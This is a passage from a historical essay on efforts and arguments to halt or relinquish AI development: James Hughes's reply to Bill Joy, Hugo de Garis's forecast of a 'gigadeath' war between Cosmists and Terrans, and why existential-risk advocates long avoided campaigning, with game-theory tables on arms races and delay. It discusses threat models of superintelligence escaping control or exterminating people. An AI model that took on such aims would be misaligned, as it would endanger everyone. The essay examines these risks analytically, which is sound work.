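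The sociologist James Hughes answered Joy in "Relinquishment or Regulation" (2001) and developed his case in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007). He agreed that the dangers were real but thought governments would never carry out a ban on technologies with so many good uses. He also argued that a ban would stop research needed to defend against new epidemics and against anyone who violated it. Hughes wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories and punish violations with measures ranging from sanctions to military force.

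Hughes's proposed agencies are less of an alternative to Joy's ban than they appear. In his own historical account, governments and companies refused to let inspectors in, and they would have the same reasons to refuse inspectors from his agencies. He conceded that the agencies might sound as quixotic as Joy's ban. Their main advantage is that countries could keep the benefits of the technology, and so would have some reason to join.

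### Whether everyone has to join

The commonest objection to renunciation is that it fails unless everyone takes part, and Joy's precedent supplies good evidence for it. After the 1972 treaty the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, and an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. The treaty had no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them, citing commercial and military secrets. (Hughes writes that it withdrew from the treaty, which is wrong.)

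It is hard to show that the United States was worse off for having stopped developing biological weapons. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it was no longer producing research for others to copy. It can therefore make sense for a country to stop unilaterally if the technology adds little to its strength. Human-level AI would add a great deal of wealth and military power, so the biological weapons precedent is weakest for AI, the case where Joy most needed it.

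Butler's novel contains a harsher version of the objection. Erewhon gave up its machines while other countries kept theirs, and the mountains protected it until a foreigner found a way in. At the end of the book, the foreigner is looking for investors to fund a gunboat so that he can ship the Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland.

All this counts against stopping unilaterally, but it doesn't show that anyone should build the machine. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever built it, would gain nothing by building it first and would have good reason to seek a treaty. The objection is much stronger for a government that thinks it could control the machine but its rivals could not, or that doesn't believe in the danger.

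A treaty also becomes more difficult as the number of possible builders grows, which weakened Joy's own case. If small groups really needed only knowledge, as he claimed, no inspectorate could find them all. Hughes thought the problem was worst for AI, where he called the idea of a facility "completely irrelevant". This has turned out to be wrong for the strongest systems, which a few companies train in huge data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors could find these far more easily than a programmer with a laptop. But Joy was right that ideas are easy to copy, and so is a finished model once somebody has published or stolen it.

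### Why no organisation followed

None of these writers founded a group to oppose thinking machines, although some of them were capable organisers. Weizenbaum had been active in the peace movement since the Vietnam War, and *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* credits him with co-founding two associations of computer professionals, one American and one German. Both associations were concerned with peace and social responsibility in general. Weizenbaum once called for "a moratorium on progress", but that demand was too general for a campaign.

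The neo-Luddites had meetings, money and a manifesto, but their adversary was industrial civilisation, so they lacked what della Porta and Diani call clearly identified opponents. In February 2001 they helped to fill a teach-in at Hunter College in New York. The teach-in was about technology and globalisation, according to *Neo Luddism*, an archived encyclopedia entry. Workers might have been more practical members, but Sale complained that American unions generally accepted automation in return for compensation. The dockers' union, for example, accepted guaranteed wages for life while container shipping eliminated 90% of the jobs.

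Joy made a more definite demand than the neo-Luddites and reached a much larger audience than Weizenbaum, but he hoped for "a much larger discussion" rather than trying to start a protest. He raised the matter at events held by the Aspen Institute, a policy forum, and suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up. He stayed at Sun, where he worked on making software more reliable, and wrote that he would have to stop this work if he ever decided it was making the world more dangerous.

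Hughes found that the essay had little effect on policy but alerted many watchdog groups to the dangers, and one of them, ETC Group, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research. Nanotechnology already had laboratories, investors and new materials whose safety critics could question. Intelligent robots were still thirty years away by Joy's own estimate. Nobody had lost a job to them, no company was selling them, and protesters would have struggled to find a developer to picket.

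## Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over intelligent machines, 1989 to 2008

In early 2001, Hugo de Garis was trying to build an artificial brain in Brussels, and he might well have welcomed protesters there. He had been telling journalists for years that his own field would split humanity, and that late in the twenty-first century the supporters and opponents of godlike machines would fight a war that killed billions of people. He meant this as a forecast, unlike the civil war over machines in Butler's novel.

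### A builder who expected opposition

De Garis, an Australian born in 1947, studied mathematics and physics and worked in the computer industry before taking a doctorate in AI in his forties. He specialised in neural networks, simulations of connected brain cells, which he evolved instead of designing. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a manuscript that became a book in 2005, describes the method. He generated 100 random strings of 2,048 binary digits. Each string set the strength of every connection in a network of 16 cells, and each network moved a set of stick legs on a screen. He then copied the strings whose legs walked furthest, with a few random changes, and discarded the rest. After hundreds of rounds the legs walked quite well. He did not usually try to learn how the winning networks worked.

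In 1993, at a laboratory in Kyoto, de Garis announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001 he had a machine that could handle about 75 million neurons, but he admitted that he had no artificial brain to show. His Brussels laboratory went bankrupt a few months later. He moved to Utah and then to China, where he began another artificial brain in 2008. He retired in 2010.

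De Garis was worried about intelligent machines before he built his hardware. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), an article for *AI Magazine*, he predicted that world politics would come to be ruled by the question of which species should dominate the planet, and he called for a world conference on it. He gave his reasons in a companion article, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He wrote that very few physicists in the 1930s had thought hard about nuclear war when their colleagues split the uranium atom, and he feared that AI researchers were repeating the mistake. A bomb has no intelligence of its own, but a machine that redesigned itself by trial and error might become too complex for anyone to understand, and then nobody could be sure that it would stay friendly.

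De Garis also liked publicity and was good at getting it. In the 1980s he had campaigned for men's liberation, with more than 150 media appearances by his own count, and this taught him that he could promote a new ideology. By 2001 he had helped found a small Hollywood company and wanted to make a film about the war he predicted. That is some reason to be cautious about his forecast, since a war suited the film better than a peaceful settlement would.

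### Artilects and the three camps

De Garis coined "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a godlike machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a human. Such a machine would far exceed the threshold for superintelligence.

De Garis gave the calculation behind the enormous number in *The Artilect War* (2008), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence that has the same title as the manuscript. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections carrying up to 10 bits a second, which makes 10¹⁶ bits a second. He expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. A handheld device could then process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain, and one the size of an asteroid far more. These figures measure speed, and he conceded that a fast computer would not be intelligent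 until neuroscientists had worked out how the brain uses its circuits.

Cosmists (from "cosmos") want to build artilects. They think that human beings, who live for 80 years in a universe billions of years old, have a duty to create the next step in evolution. De Garis expected Cosmism to become a religion for scientists. He explained its appeal with a story about an alien who visits the earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. The bacteria are no worse off, but there will never be a Beethoven. To a Cosmist, refusing to build artilects would be the same kind of loss. De Garis also counted economic and military momentum among the arguments for Cosmism, though momentum is a reason to think that nobody could stop artilects, not a reason to want them.

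Terrans (from *terra*, the earth) want nobody to build artilects. They fear that such a machine might exterminate people as casually as people swat mosquitoes, and they believe no one could calculate the chance of this in advance. De Garis also attributed to them a less rational motive, an inherited fear of anything alien. They resent the Cosmists for risking the lives of billions of people without their consent. De Garis admitted he had chosen the two names to favour the Cosmists.

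The biography in Danaylov's *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012) uses the name Cyborgists for people who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. De Garis had earlier called them Cyborgs. Some hope to prevent the conflict this way, because if everyone became an artilect, there would be no Terrans left. De Garis thought this naive, since people would not all convert at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of the new material would outperform the brain around it by a factor of trillions, so Terrans would think a mother who had it put into her baby had replaced the child with a machine.

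De Garis was divided. He wrote "Publicly I'm Terran" but said that privately he was a Cosmist. He wanted to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain and dreaded being known as the father of "gigadeath", his word for deaths in the billions. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he said he knew something of what genocide meant. In the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he called human extinction a lesser tragedy than never seeing the birth of the artilects. In the manuscript, though, he called the idea of billions dying for the Cosmist dream "totally repulsive". He kept working because he expected artificial brains to be useful for about another 30 years before they became dangerous, and he thought people could decide closer to that time whether to stop.

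De Garis kept building because he badly wanted the machine to exist, whereas Leila, the safety worker who stays at her laboratory, keeps building because she fears a more careless competitor. A few AI researchers today also welcome the prospect of machines replacing people.

### From household robots to gigadeath

The argument for war has six steps:

1. Technology will make artilects feasible in the twenty-first century.
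2. The public will notice, because household robots and similar products will become visibly cleverer every year.
3. Nobody will be able to predict how an artilect will treat people, so Terrans will conclude that only never building one brings the risk to zero.
4. Terrans will have to strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would lose.
5. Cosmists will foresee the strike and arm themselves.
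6. A war fought with the weapons of the late twenty-first century will kill billions.

De Garis gave two different accounts of how the war would come about. In the 2001 manuscript, a disaster such as a robot poisoning its owners leads the United Nations to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. The remaining Cosmists, perhaps only a few hundred, build a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to annihilate the other. In the 2008 paper, political parties form on Earth, followed by arson at robot factories and assassinations of company heads. The Terrans then seize a world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million, and the Cosmists, who have their own army, fight back.

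### How well the early steps hold

De Garis was right to take thinking machines seriously but wrong about how they would develop. IBM researchers stored one bit on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory. Today's strongest models run on silicon chips and depend little on atomic-scale memory or evolved circuits. In 2001 he doubted that machines would match human intelligence within 50 years, yet Huang and Brockman were announcing AGI 25 years later. Nobody has shown that anything could be trillions of trillions of times as intelligent as a person, or what that would mean. The argument doesn't require such a machine, because one only somewhat more intelligent than its makers could frighten people just as badly.

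De Garis also had a good idea of what would alarm the public. He predicted that talking machines would begin as amusing toys and that people would joke about their limitations, but that after several rapid improvements people would start to ask how clever the companies meant to let the machines get. PauseAI began in 2023, a few months after millions of people had started using such a machine, the chatbot ChatGPT.

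De Garis was less accurate about why people would object. He expected robots to do the boring jobs and make everyone richer, so he hardly considered illustrators like Ruth and her colleagues. A government could satisfy many of them with compensation and limits on AI, but those measures would not satisfy people who expected to die.

Almost by definition, the risk from artilects is zero only if nobody ever builds them. But people seldom insist on zero risk, and even a ban would not provide it unless everyone could be certain that nobody was cheating. De Garis thought Terrans would insist on zero risk because evolved circuits are too complex to predict. He had a point, since developers now train networks by a different method and still cannot tell from the result exactly how a model will behave. But people can know a good deal about how dangerous something is without predicting it exactly, and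 developers can test a model before they release it. De Garis replied that a test might itself set off runaway growth in intelligence, which is a good reason to start with weak models and proceed slowly.

### Projecting the number of dead

To estimate the death toll, de Garis graphed the deaths in major wars. He gave 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He then extended the curve to the late twenty-first century, where it reached billions.

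By de Garis's figures, the death toll of a major war grew between 50-fold and 100-fold from 1815 to 1945. If it kept growing at the same rate, a major war in 2090 would kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people. The higher figure is about twice the world's present population, which suggests that the method is flawed.

Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and de Garis chose them himself. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864 and killed perhaps 20 million people, would not fit the curve. Some of the growth in death tolls is due to the world's population, which more than doubled between Napoleon's time and Hitler's. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. A graph of past wars also cannot show that Cosmists and Terrans will fight one.

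De Garis hardly needed the graph, because a full nuclear war could already have killed billions when he was writing. But the United States and the Soviet Union had such weapons for decades without using them on each other, probably in part because each knew the other would retaliate. De Garis compared the stand-off between earth and asteroid to the nuclear balance of terror, but he assumed that deterrence would fail this time.

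### The headcount against a first strike

The Terrans in the forecast justify a first strike by arguing that killing a few million Cosmists is better than letting billions of people die. De Garis compares them to a householder who shoots a burglar for killing his family, but the burglar has already started killing, whereas an artilect might be harmless or never work.

Comparing death tolls can allow for that uncertainty. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that building the machine might kill them all, and that a war would certainly prevent that. On average, the war saves more lives than it takes only if the risk of extinction is greater than the number of war dead divided by 8 billion. If the war killed 5 million people, that threshold would be about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,600, which is low enough that a frightened person might well accept the war.

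De Garis, however, predicts a larger war, in which the Cosmists will be ready and billions will die. A war that killed 1 billion people would be expected to save more lives than it took only if the extinction risk were above 12.5%. The Terrans might also lose. In one reply to a reader, de Garis gave them "at least a 50-50 chance" of winning, and an even chance doubles the extinction risk needed at every death toll.

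| People killed in the war | Extinction risk needed if the war is certain to succeed | Extinction risk needed if it has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| 1 billion | 12.5% | 25% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 100% |

Even these figures overstate the case for war. De Garis expected the survivors of a defeated Cosmist movement to try again, over several wars if necessary, until they won. In that case the Terrans would kill billions of people only to delay the machines. The calculation also assumes that the Terrans have no peaceful way to reduce the risk. Suppose a treaty could reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%. A war could then remove only the remaining 5%, which would save 400 million lives on average but kill 1 billion people.

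The headcount argument therefore undermines itself. It supports a strike only if few people would die, and de Garis says many would, because the Cosmists will anticipate the Terrans' arguments and prepare. But the Terrans can anticipate those preparations too. If they expected billions of deaths in retaliation, the same concern for human life that led them to consider a strike would give them a strong reason to hold back. De Garis's forecast of war therefore assumes that the Terrans will fail to foresee the retaliation.

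Someone who cares about existential risk could object that extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Counting those generations lowers the threshold a great deal. But it doesn't improve the chance of victory or make a treaty less worth trying, and a war that killed billions might itself end in extinction. Many people would also say that killing scientists for what they might build is murder, however many lives it might save.

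### Compromise, law and rival states

De Garis accepted that most people would be partly Cosmist and partly Terran, but he called the decision binary because humanity either builds artilects or does not. This leaves out when to build them and how far to go. Owen, who wants a pause until researchers can show that the machine is safe, is a Terran now but might not be one in 2050. The Terrans in the manuscript would accept useful robots below an agreed limit, and the two sides can bargain over where to set it. De Garis himself took a middle position when he proposed to carry on for 30 years and then let people decide.

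He often compared the dispute he predicted to the one between capitalists and communists over who should own capital. That dispute caused much bloodshed, but many countries settled it at home with welfare states and mixed economies, and the two superpowers never fought the war that many feared.

In 1990 de Garis doubted that any ban would work without a world state, and suggested that the danger was reason enough to create a "skeleton world government". In the manuscript he described what might happen under a United Nations ban. Japan might refuse to comply if Korea or China carried on, countries that had accepted the ban might impose embargoes on those that had not, and the police might have to spy on people's homes. He thought every country would most probably give in eventually.

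By that point the Terrans have won almost everything politically, and the war depends on a few hundred fugitives secretly building what the whole world has outlawed. This would be difficult with present technology, because the strongest models need huge data centres, which would be hard to disguise as a mine. De Garis also listed eight ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe, and found none of them likely. Four begin with the Cosmists escaping into space, and none consists simply of a treaty being kept.

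De Garis's account of governments is also inconsistent. Early in the manuscript, the United States and China cannot stop development because each fears the other's robot soldiers, and they protect their weapons laboratories even against a Terran majority. Later, every government agrees to a ban. If he was right about the rivalry, a war between states is more likely than a war between Cosmists and Terrans. One government might attack another's laboratories to avoid falling behind, and there would be Cosmists and Terrans on both sides. De Garis never explains why people would fight their own countrymen over artilects when their governments already had armies and a foreign rival.

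### Early reactions

In August 1997, after *Wired* interviewed de Garis, the programmer Hal Finney summarised de Garis's views for a mailing list of technology enthusiasts. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) noted that Moravec had described a similar future with a calmer beginning, in which machines in space would leave the earth alone for some time. De Garis was then working on a brain of a million neurons, and Finney remarked that he had "a ways to go before his machines take over". Two years later, *Artilects & stuff* (1999), another post to such a list, called the forecast "probably old hat to most", agreed with it sarcastically, and mentioned a website where people could join a Cosmists team.

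Outsiders were less sure whether to take the forecast seriously. De Garis tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects, and Singer replied that he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". A literary agent called an early draft "fantastical". Another critic called de Garis a "technoquack" and noted that he was looking for a Hollywood agent. AI's poor reputation can't have helped. According to World Wide Words' *Artilect*, a note on the new word, the term "artificial intelligence" had become a joke in some circles after decades of disappointment.

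One sympathetic reader, a former reporter, warned de Garis that his horror stories might lead people to demand a ban on AI research, like the bans several countries had recently placed on human cloning. De Garis called this good advice and said he would "perhaps" tone things down if public opinion became too hostile.

His lecture audiences took him more seriously. He asked them to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did, and he thought such an even division would make the war more bitter. However, people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are hardly typical, and surveys of the general public now find much less enthusiasm. Voting in a lecture is also very different from being willing to fight in a war.

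The world conference that de Garis called for in 1989 did not take place. The nearest thing was an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2009, where AI scientists debated limits on their research, according to Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference*. *The Artilect Debate* (De Garis and Halioris, 2009) put the case more mildly, warning of possible "conflict on a global scale" and calling for research and discussion. By 2012 de Garis was advising on another film, and he told Danaylov that the issue should be mainstream by 2014. He had predicted a Terran movement for more than twenty years but had not tried to organise one, which is unsurprising because he hoped the Cosmists would win.

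## Why existential-risk advocates kept away from opposition, 2000 to 2022

After 2000, a small network of philosophers and programmers came to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone. Like de Garis, most of them also wanted it built, in a safe form that they hoped would cure diseases and abolish ageing. For about twenty years the network tried to work out how to build it safely and hardly ever campaigned against building it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) collected and answered their reasons for not campaigning, and argued that risk advocates had dismissed the idea of slowing AI down too quickly.

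### Transhumanists who wanted the machine

Several of the first risk advocates met on an email list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, joined the list in 1995 and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught writer, was also on the list as a teenager. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

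Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger when he founded the institute, according to a participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a late-2025 LessWrong debate about its early plans. He soon changed his mind. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he tried to work out how to design a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would be benevolent and stay that way as it rewrote itself. According to Alex_Altair's LessWrong summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, the project appealed partly because AI, unlike other dangerous technologies, "can be given a conscience", and a friendly one could help people with every later problem. Anyone who believed this would see a permanent ban on AI as giving up the best available protection against the engineered germs and tiny machines that Joy feared.

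In a talk quoted in the 2025 debate, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a friendly AI, and that "'Someone' is us". Participants disagree about how long the institute intended to build one itself. But an organisation that intended to build such an AI was badly placed to ask everyone else to stop.

The institute explained its position on bans in a short 2010 paper by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* responded to Joy's call for restrictions by arguing that a well-designed AI could eradicate diseases and help avert nuclear war. Those benefits, together with the advantage AI would give over competitors, would also make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Owen could accept these claims about the benefits and still want a pause until the machine was safe, so only the difficulty of enforcement is an argument against his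 position.

### Strategies that need everyone

Yudkowsky (2008) made the fuller case in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most voters, researchers or countries. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone refuses to cooperate. He thought slowing down a dangerous technology required a majoritarian strategy, which was difficult, and halting one tended to require a unanimous strategy, which was impossible.

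He advised readers against starting a mass movement unless they would give it their whole lives, and warned that history books record the few movements that succeed and leave out the many that don't. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars would be hard but vastly easier than changing politics across the world. He also thought the first superintelligence might become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, so a group that built a friendly one before anyone else built a dangerous one could protect everybody without persuading them first.

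The weakest premise is that a halt needs everyone's cooperation. That would be true if any competent programmer could build human-level AI, and the institute did expect AI to depend mainly on new insights into software. But the strongest systems turned out to need huge data centres, so a halt would need only a small number of governments and chip suppliers to cooperate, though even that would be very hard to obtain.

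Yudkowsky put the objection better in 2022, in a passage Grace quotes. He argued that if the leading developers all stopped, weaker ones would catch up as chips spread and methods improved, so restraint would only delay the disaster unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. Grace replied that a delay might be very valuable, because safety researchers would get more done, governments would change, and public opinion can shift very fast, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic.

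The comparison with politics also assumed that the local strategy could work. Yudkowsky called it an extremely difficult technical challenge, and his group would have had to succeed at the first attempt, before less careful rivals did. A political campaign with a 2% chance of success looks foolish if a research programme has a 20% chance, but reasonable if the research has no chance. By 2022 Yudkowsky had almost lost hope in the research. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban.

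### Inevitability and the order of inventions

Many people thought a halt was futile because they believed somebody always builds what can be built. Bostrom gave a careful version of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide.

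Even if the conjecture is true, human-level AI could arrive in 2030 or in 2300, and Owen's pause might end long before the later date. The conjecture also does not apply if the effort stops, which is what supporters of a ban want. Bostrom did not use it to argue that policy is pointless.

Grace attacked the cruder belief that economic forces make valuable technologies unstoppable. She listed about ten, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and genetically modified food, that people had pursued far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that was killing about 500,000 people a year. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a set of case studies, similarly found that social attitudes strongly affect whether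 anyone develops a technology. For example, if Pfizer had broken medical norms by deliberately infecting volunteers with Covid to test its vaccine, it might have lost its standing among doctors as well as being fined.

These examples show that restraint is common, including between countries that never signed an agreement about it. They are less reassuring about AI. No country expected to lose a war by not cloning humans, and the vaccine ban shows that excessive caution can also kill people.

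Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. This approach assumes that people can change the order of inventions even if they cannot prevent any of them. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology. He wanted friendly AI to come first because it would help people control nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would make computers faster without making AI friendlier.

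Taken literally, Bostrom's recommendation supports opponents of AI as much as safety researchers, because half of it is to slow down dangerous technology. In practice, risk advocates mostly worked on safety research. Grace found that they often told each other not to speed AI up, but rarely discussed actively slowing it down. Some even thought that faster progress might be safer. She quotes Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2015 that advanced AI could help with other catastrophic risks, so the world would spend less time exposed to them if AI came sooner. That argument works only if the AI itself is safe enough, which was in dispute.

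### What delay costs people now alive

A ten-year pause might deprive Owen's father of a cure, and many transhumanists feared the same for themselves. Grace reported that some risk advocates found it painful to imagine dying, as their ancestors had, just before a technology arrived that could have saved them.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a civilisation spread across the galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay in reaching that stage would lose an enormous number of possible lives. But extinction would lose all of them, and he calculated that, for someone who counts future people as much as present ones, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

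He returned to the question in February 2026 and counted only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building the machine with having dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeded, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, building it immediately gives people more expected years than never building it as long as

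(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

Bostrom's fuller model adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger, though some people die in the meantime. He represents a life expectancy of 40 years as a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI were 20%, waiting another year would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk to about 18% or less. For most starting points in his model, the best wait is a few years at most.

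That model overstates the harm of short delays. A one-in-40 annual death rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. At the real rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 20% to about 19.4%. The difference matters less over several decades, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

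The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be taking the decision for eight billion people, most of whom it hadn't asked. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though, at 58, he should have more to gain from an early launch than most people.

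Opponents can also reduce what people would lose by waiting. Grace thought that narrower AI might do much for medicine without a general superintelligence, and *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would exempt supervised medical AI from a halt. Bostrom agrees that a longer postponement might be best if effective treatments for ageing arrived some other way.

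Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a machine capable of human-level AI, then pause briefly before using it fully, because a real system would teach safety researchers more than a hypothetical one. His paper is easily mistaken for a call to rush, and the newsletter writer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark headed his summary of it "so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). Bostrom adds that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself. He had planned a second analysis from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but wrote in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it "might never get done".

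Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another. Civilian work might move to military laboratories. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so progress would be explosive when it ended. A pause that resulted from a mass movement against AI would be more likely to become permanent than one officials arranged quietly. This last danger is real, because a mass movement would include people who, like Ruth, want a permanent ban.

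But the late pause he prefers would be short. He thinks the best kind is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its competitors, and he says any lead is now only a few months. A longer halt would need a government or a treaty, and somebody would have to prepare for that in advance.

### The fear that only careful developers would stop

Governments fear less careful rivals just as Leila does. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked staff and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, whether the United States would prevent AI, they agreed it would not, since this would make a foreign power more likely to build it first (quoted in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*). Grace found a similar argument in a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. The post argued that a campaign against AI would mostly influence the American companies that cared about safety, so the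 most reckless developers would get ahead.

Grace replied with some simple games between two players. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then supposed that if either player builds AI, there is a 50% chance that both lose ten units because everyone dies. If they survive, the arms race goes on as before. These are a player's average results:

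| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You do not build** | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build.

With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and joining a rival who is already building is worthwhile if it is below 90%. She stressed that she had made the payoffs up. Under them, human extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because in this game a second builder doesn't add to the danger both players already face.

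So Alexander's worry is partly justified. If a rival is certain to build, a player loses by stopping alone, even when the risk is high, and giving extinction more weight does not change this. But in the same game, both players have a strong reason to agree not to build, provided each can check on the other.

Grace also tried a more complicated model in which safety work by one side partly protects the other. In one example, the AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent was investing everything in speed. The best strategy was still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because half of the safety benefit would carry over to the opponent's AI. This result depends on the opponent being willing to use a rival's safety research, which is far from certain.

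### The forum debates of 2010 to 2012

Members of LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had helped to start, occasionally asked why they weren't trying to stop AI. One discussion followed *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post that criticised the Singularity Institute and that its author partly withdrew in 2014. A participant quoted a message from James Hughes, who had rejected Joy's ban but found the institute's behaviour baffling. He wrote that its supporters thought AI would probably annihilate humanity, yet gave AI enthusiasts standing ovations at their conferences instead of waging a "desperate politico-military struggle" against the research.

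In one reply, someone who put the chance of death by AI at 75% or more still called it "utter folly" to try to prevent AI indefinitely, since the attempt would eventually fail. Another participant guessed that a serious global ban might delay AI by ten years by disrupting funding, recruitment and open publication, and that researchers could use the time to learn how to copy human minds into computers. But the same person doubted that governments would act until AI was so close that a ban would be "worse than worthless". That was a reasonable forecast of when politicians would become interested, though data centres have made a late ban more practical than this person expected.

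There was also talk of an "anti-Summit", where critics would respond to the institute's annual Singularity Summit. One participant wanted it to stay technical and avoid the politics of Hughes's own institute. This reflects a wider fear among risk advocates that a public campaign would replace careful arguments with crude ones. They worried that it would make people fear the wrong dangers, lead politicians to pass useless laws, and divide the public along party lines.

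Grace thought understanding AI mattered less to someone who only wanted to slow it down. Regulators can slow an industry they understand little about, often by accident, and public dislike held back genetic engineering though most people didn't know how it worked. She was probably right about slowing AI in general, but a clumsy law might burden hospitals with paperwork and miss the few systems that could be catastrophic. Campaigners who want a particular threshold, or a pause that ends when the danger has passed, need lawmakers who understand the subject.

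In 2012 the programmer Wei Dai came closer to opposing AI research as a whole in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*. He disliked the phrase "AI risk" because he thought it let researchers believe their work was harmless as long as it was unlikely to destroy the earth immediately. He argued that the real task was to build, or become, a superintelligence that shared human values, and he expected this to be very hard. He considered any AI progress that did not help with this task bad, because it left less time to complete it.

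When somebody asked what an AI researcher who accepted this should do next, Dai suggested persuading the most promising researchers to change careers, lobbying funding agencies and policymakers, and publicising the argument so that talented students stayed away from the field. Researchers who would not give up their work could continue it in secret, paid by the institute. Dai had already turned down offers to co-author papers on his own ideas, but he hoped only to slow AI down "some".

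Other members raised objections that a campaign would have to answer. One wrote that the group already looked to most people like "a modern day version of a doomsday cult". Another asked whether statistics, speech recognition and self-driving cars counted as AI progress, and Dai admitted that there was no natural place to draw the line. A third objection was that the institute would be hypocritical to ask everyone to give up the technology while its friends developed it. This objection does not apply to protesters who have no plan to build the technology themselves. The critic who raised it suggested that splitting the organisation into "neo-luddute activists" and a development team, at least cosmetically, might soften the public relations problem.

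Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the whole range of proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey first published in 2013. They gave relinquishment its own section, tracing the idea back to Butler, but concluded that it was not viable because they knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a technology with so many uses. The lack of a known precedent is good evidence against a permanent ban but much weaker evidence against a pause. Yampolskiy later became one of the best-known opponents of superintelligence, and Bostrom's 2026 paper names him among the writers who compare building it to Russian roulette.

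### Cooperation with the laboratories, 2015 to 2017

By the time of the survey, risk advocates had friends in the industry whom they did not want to lose. Shane Legg heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute. Safety researchers needed developers to adopt their methods, and developers seemed unlikely to listen to people who wanted to shut them down. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

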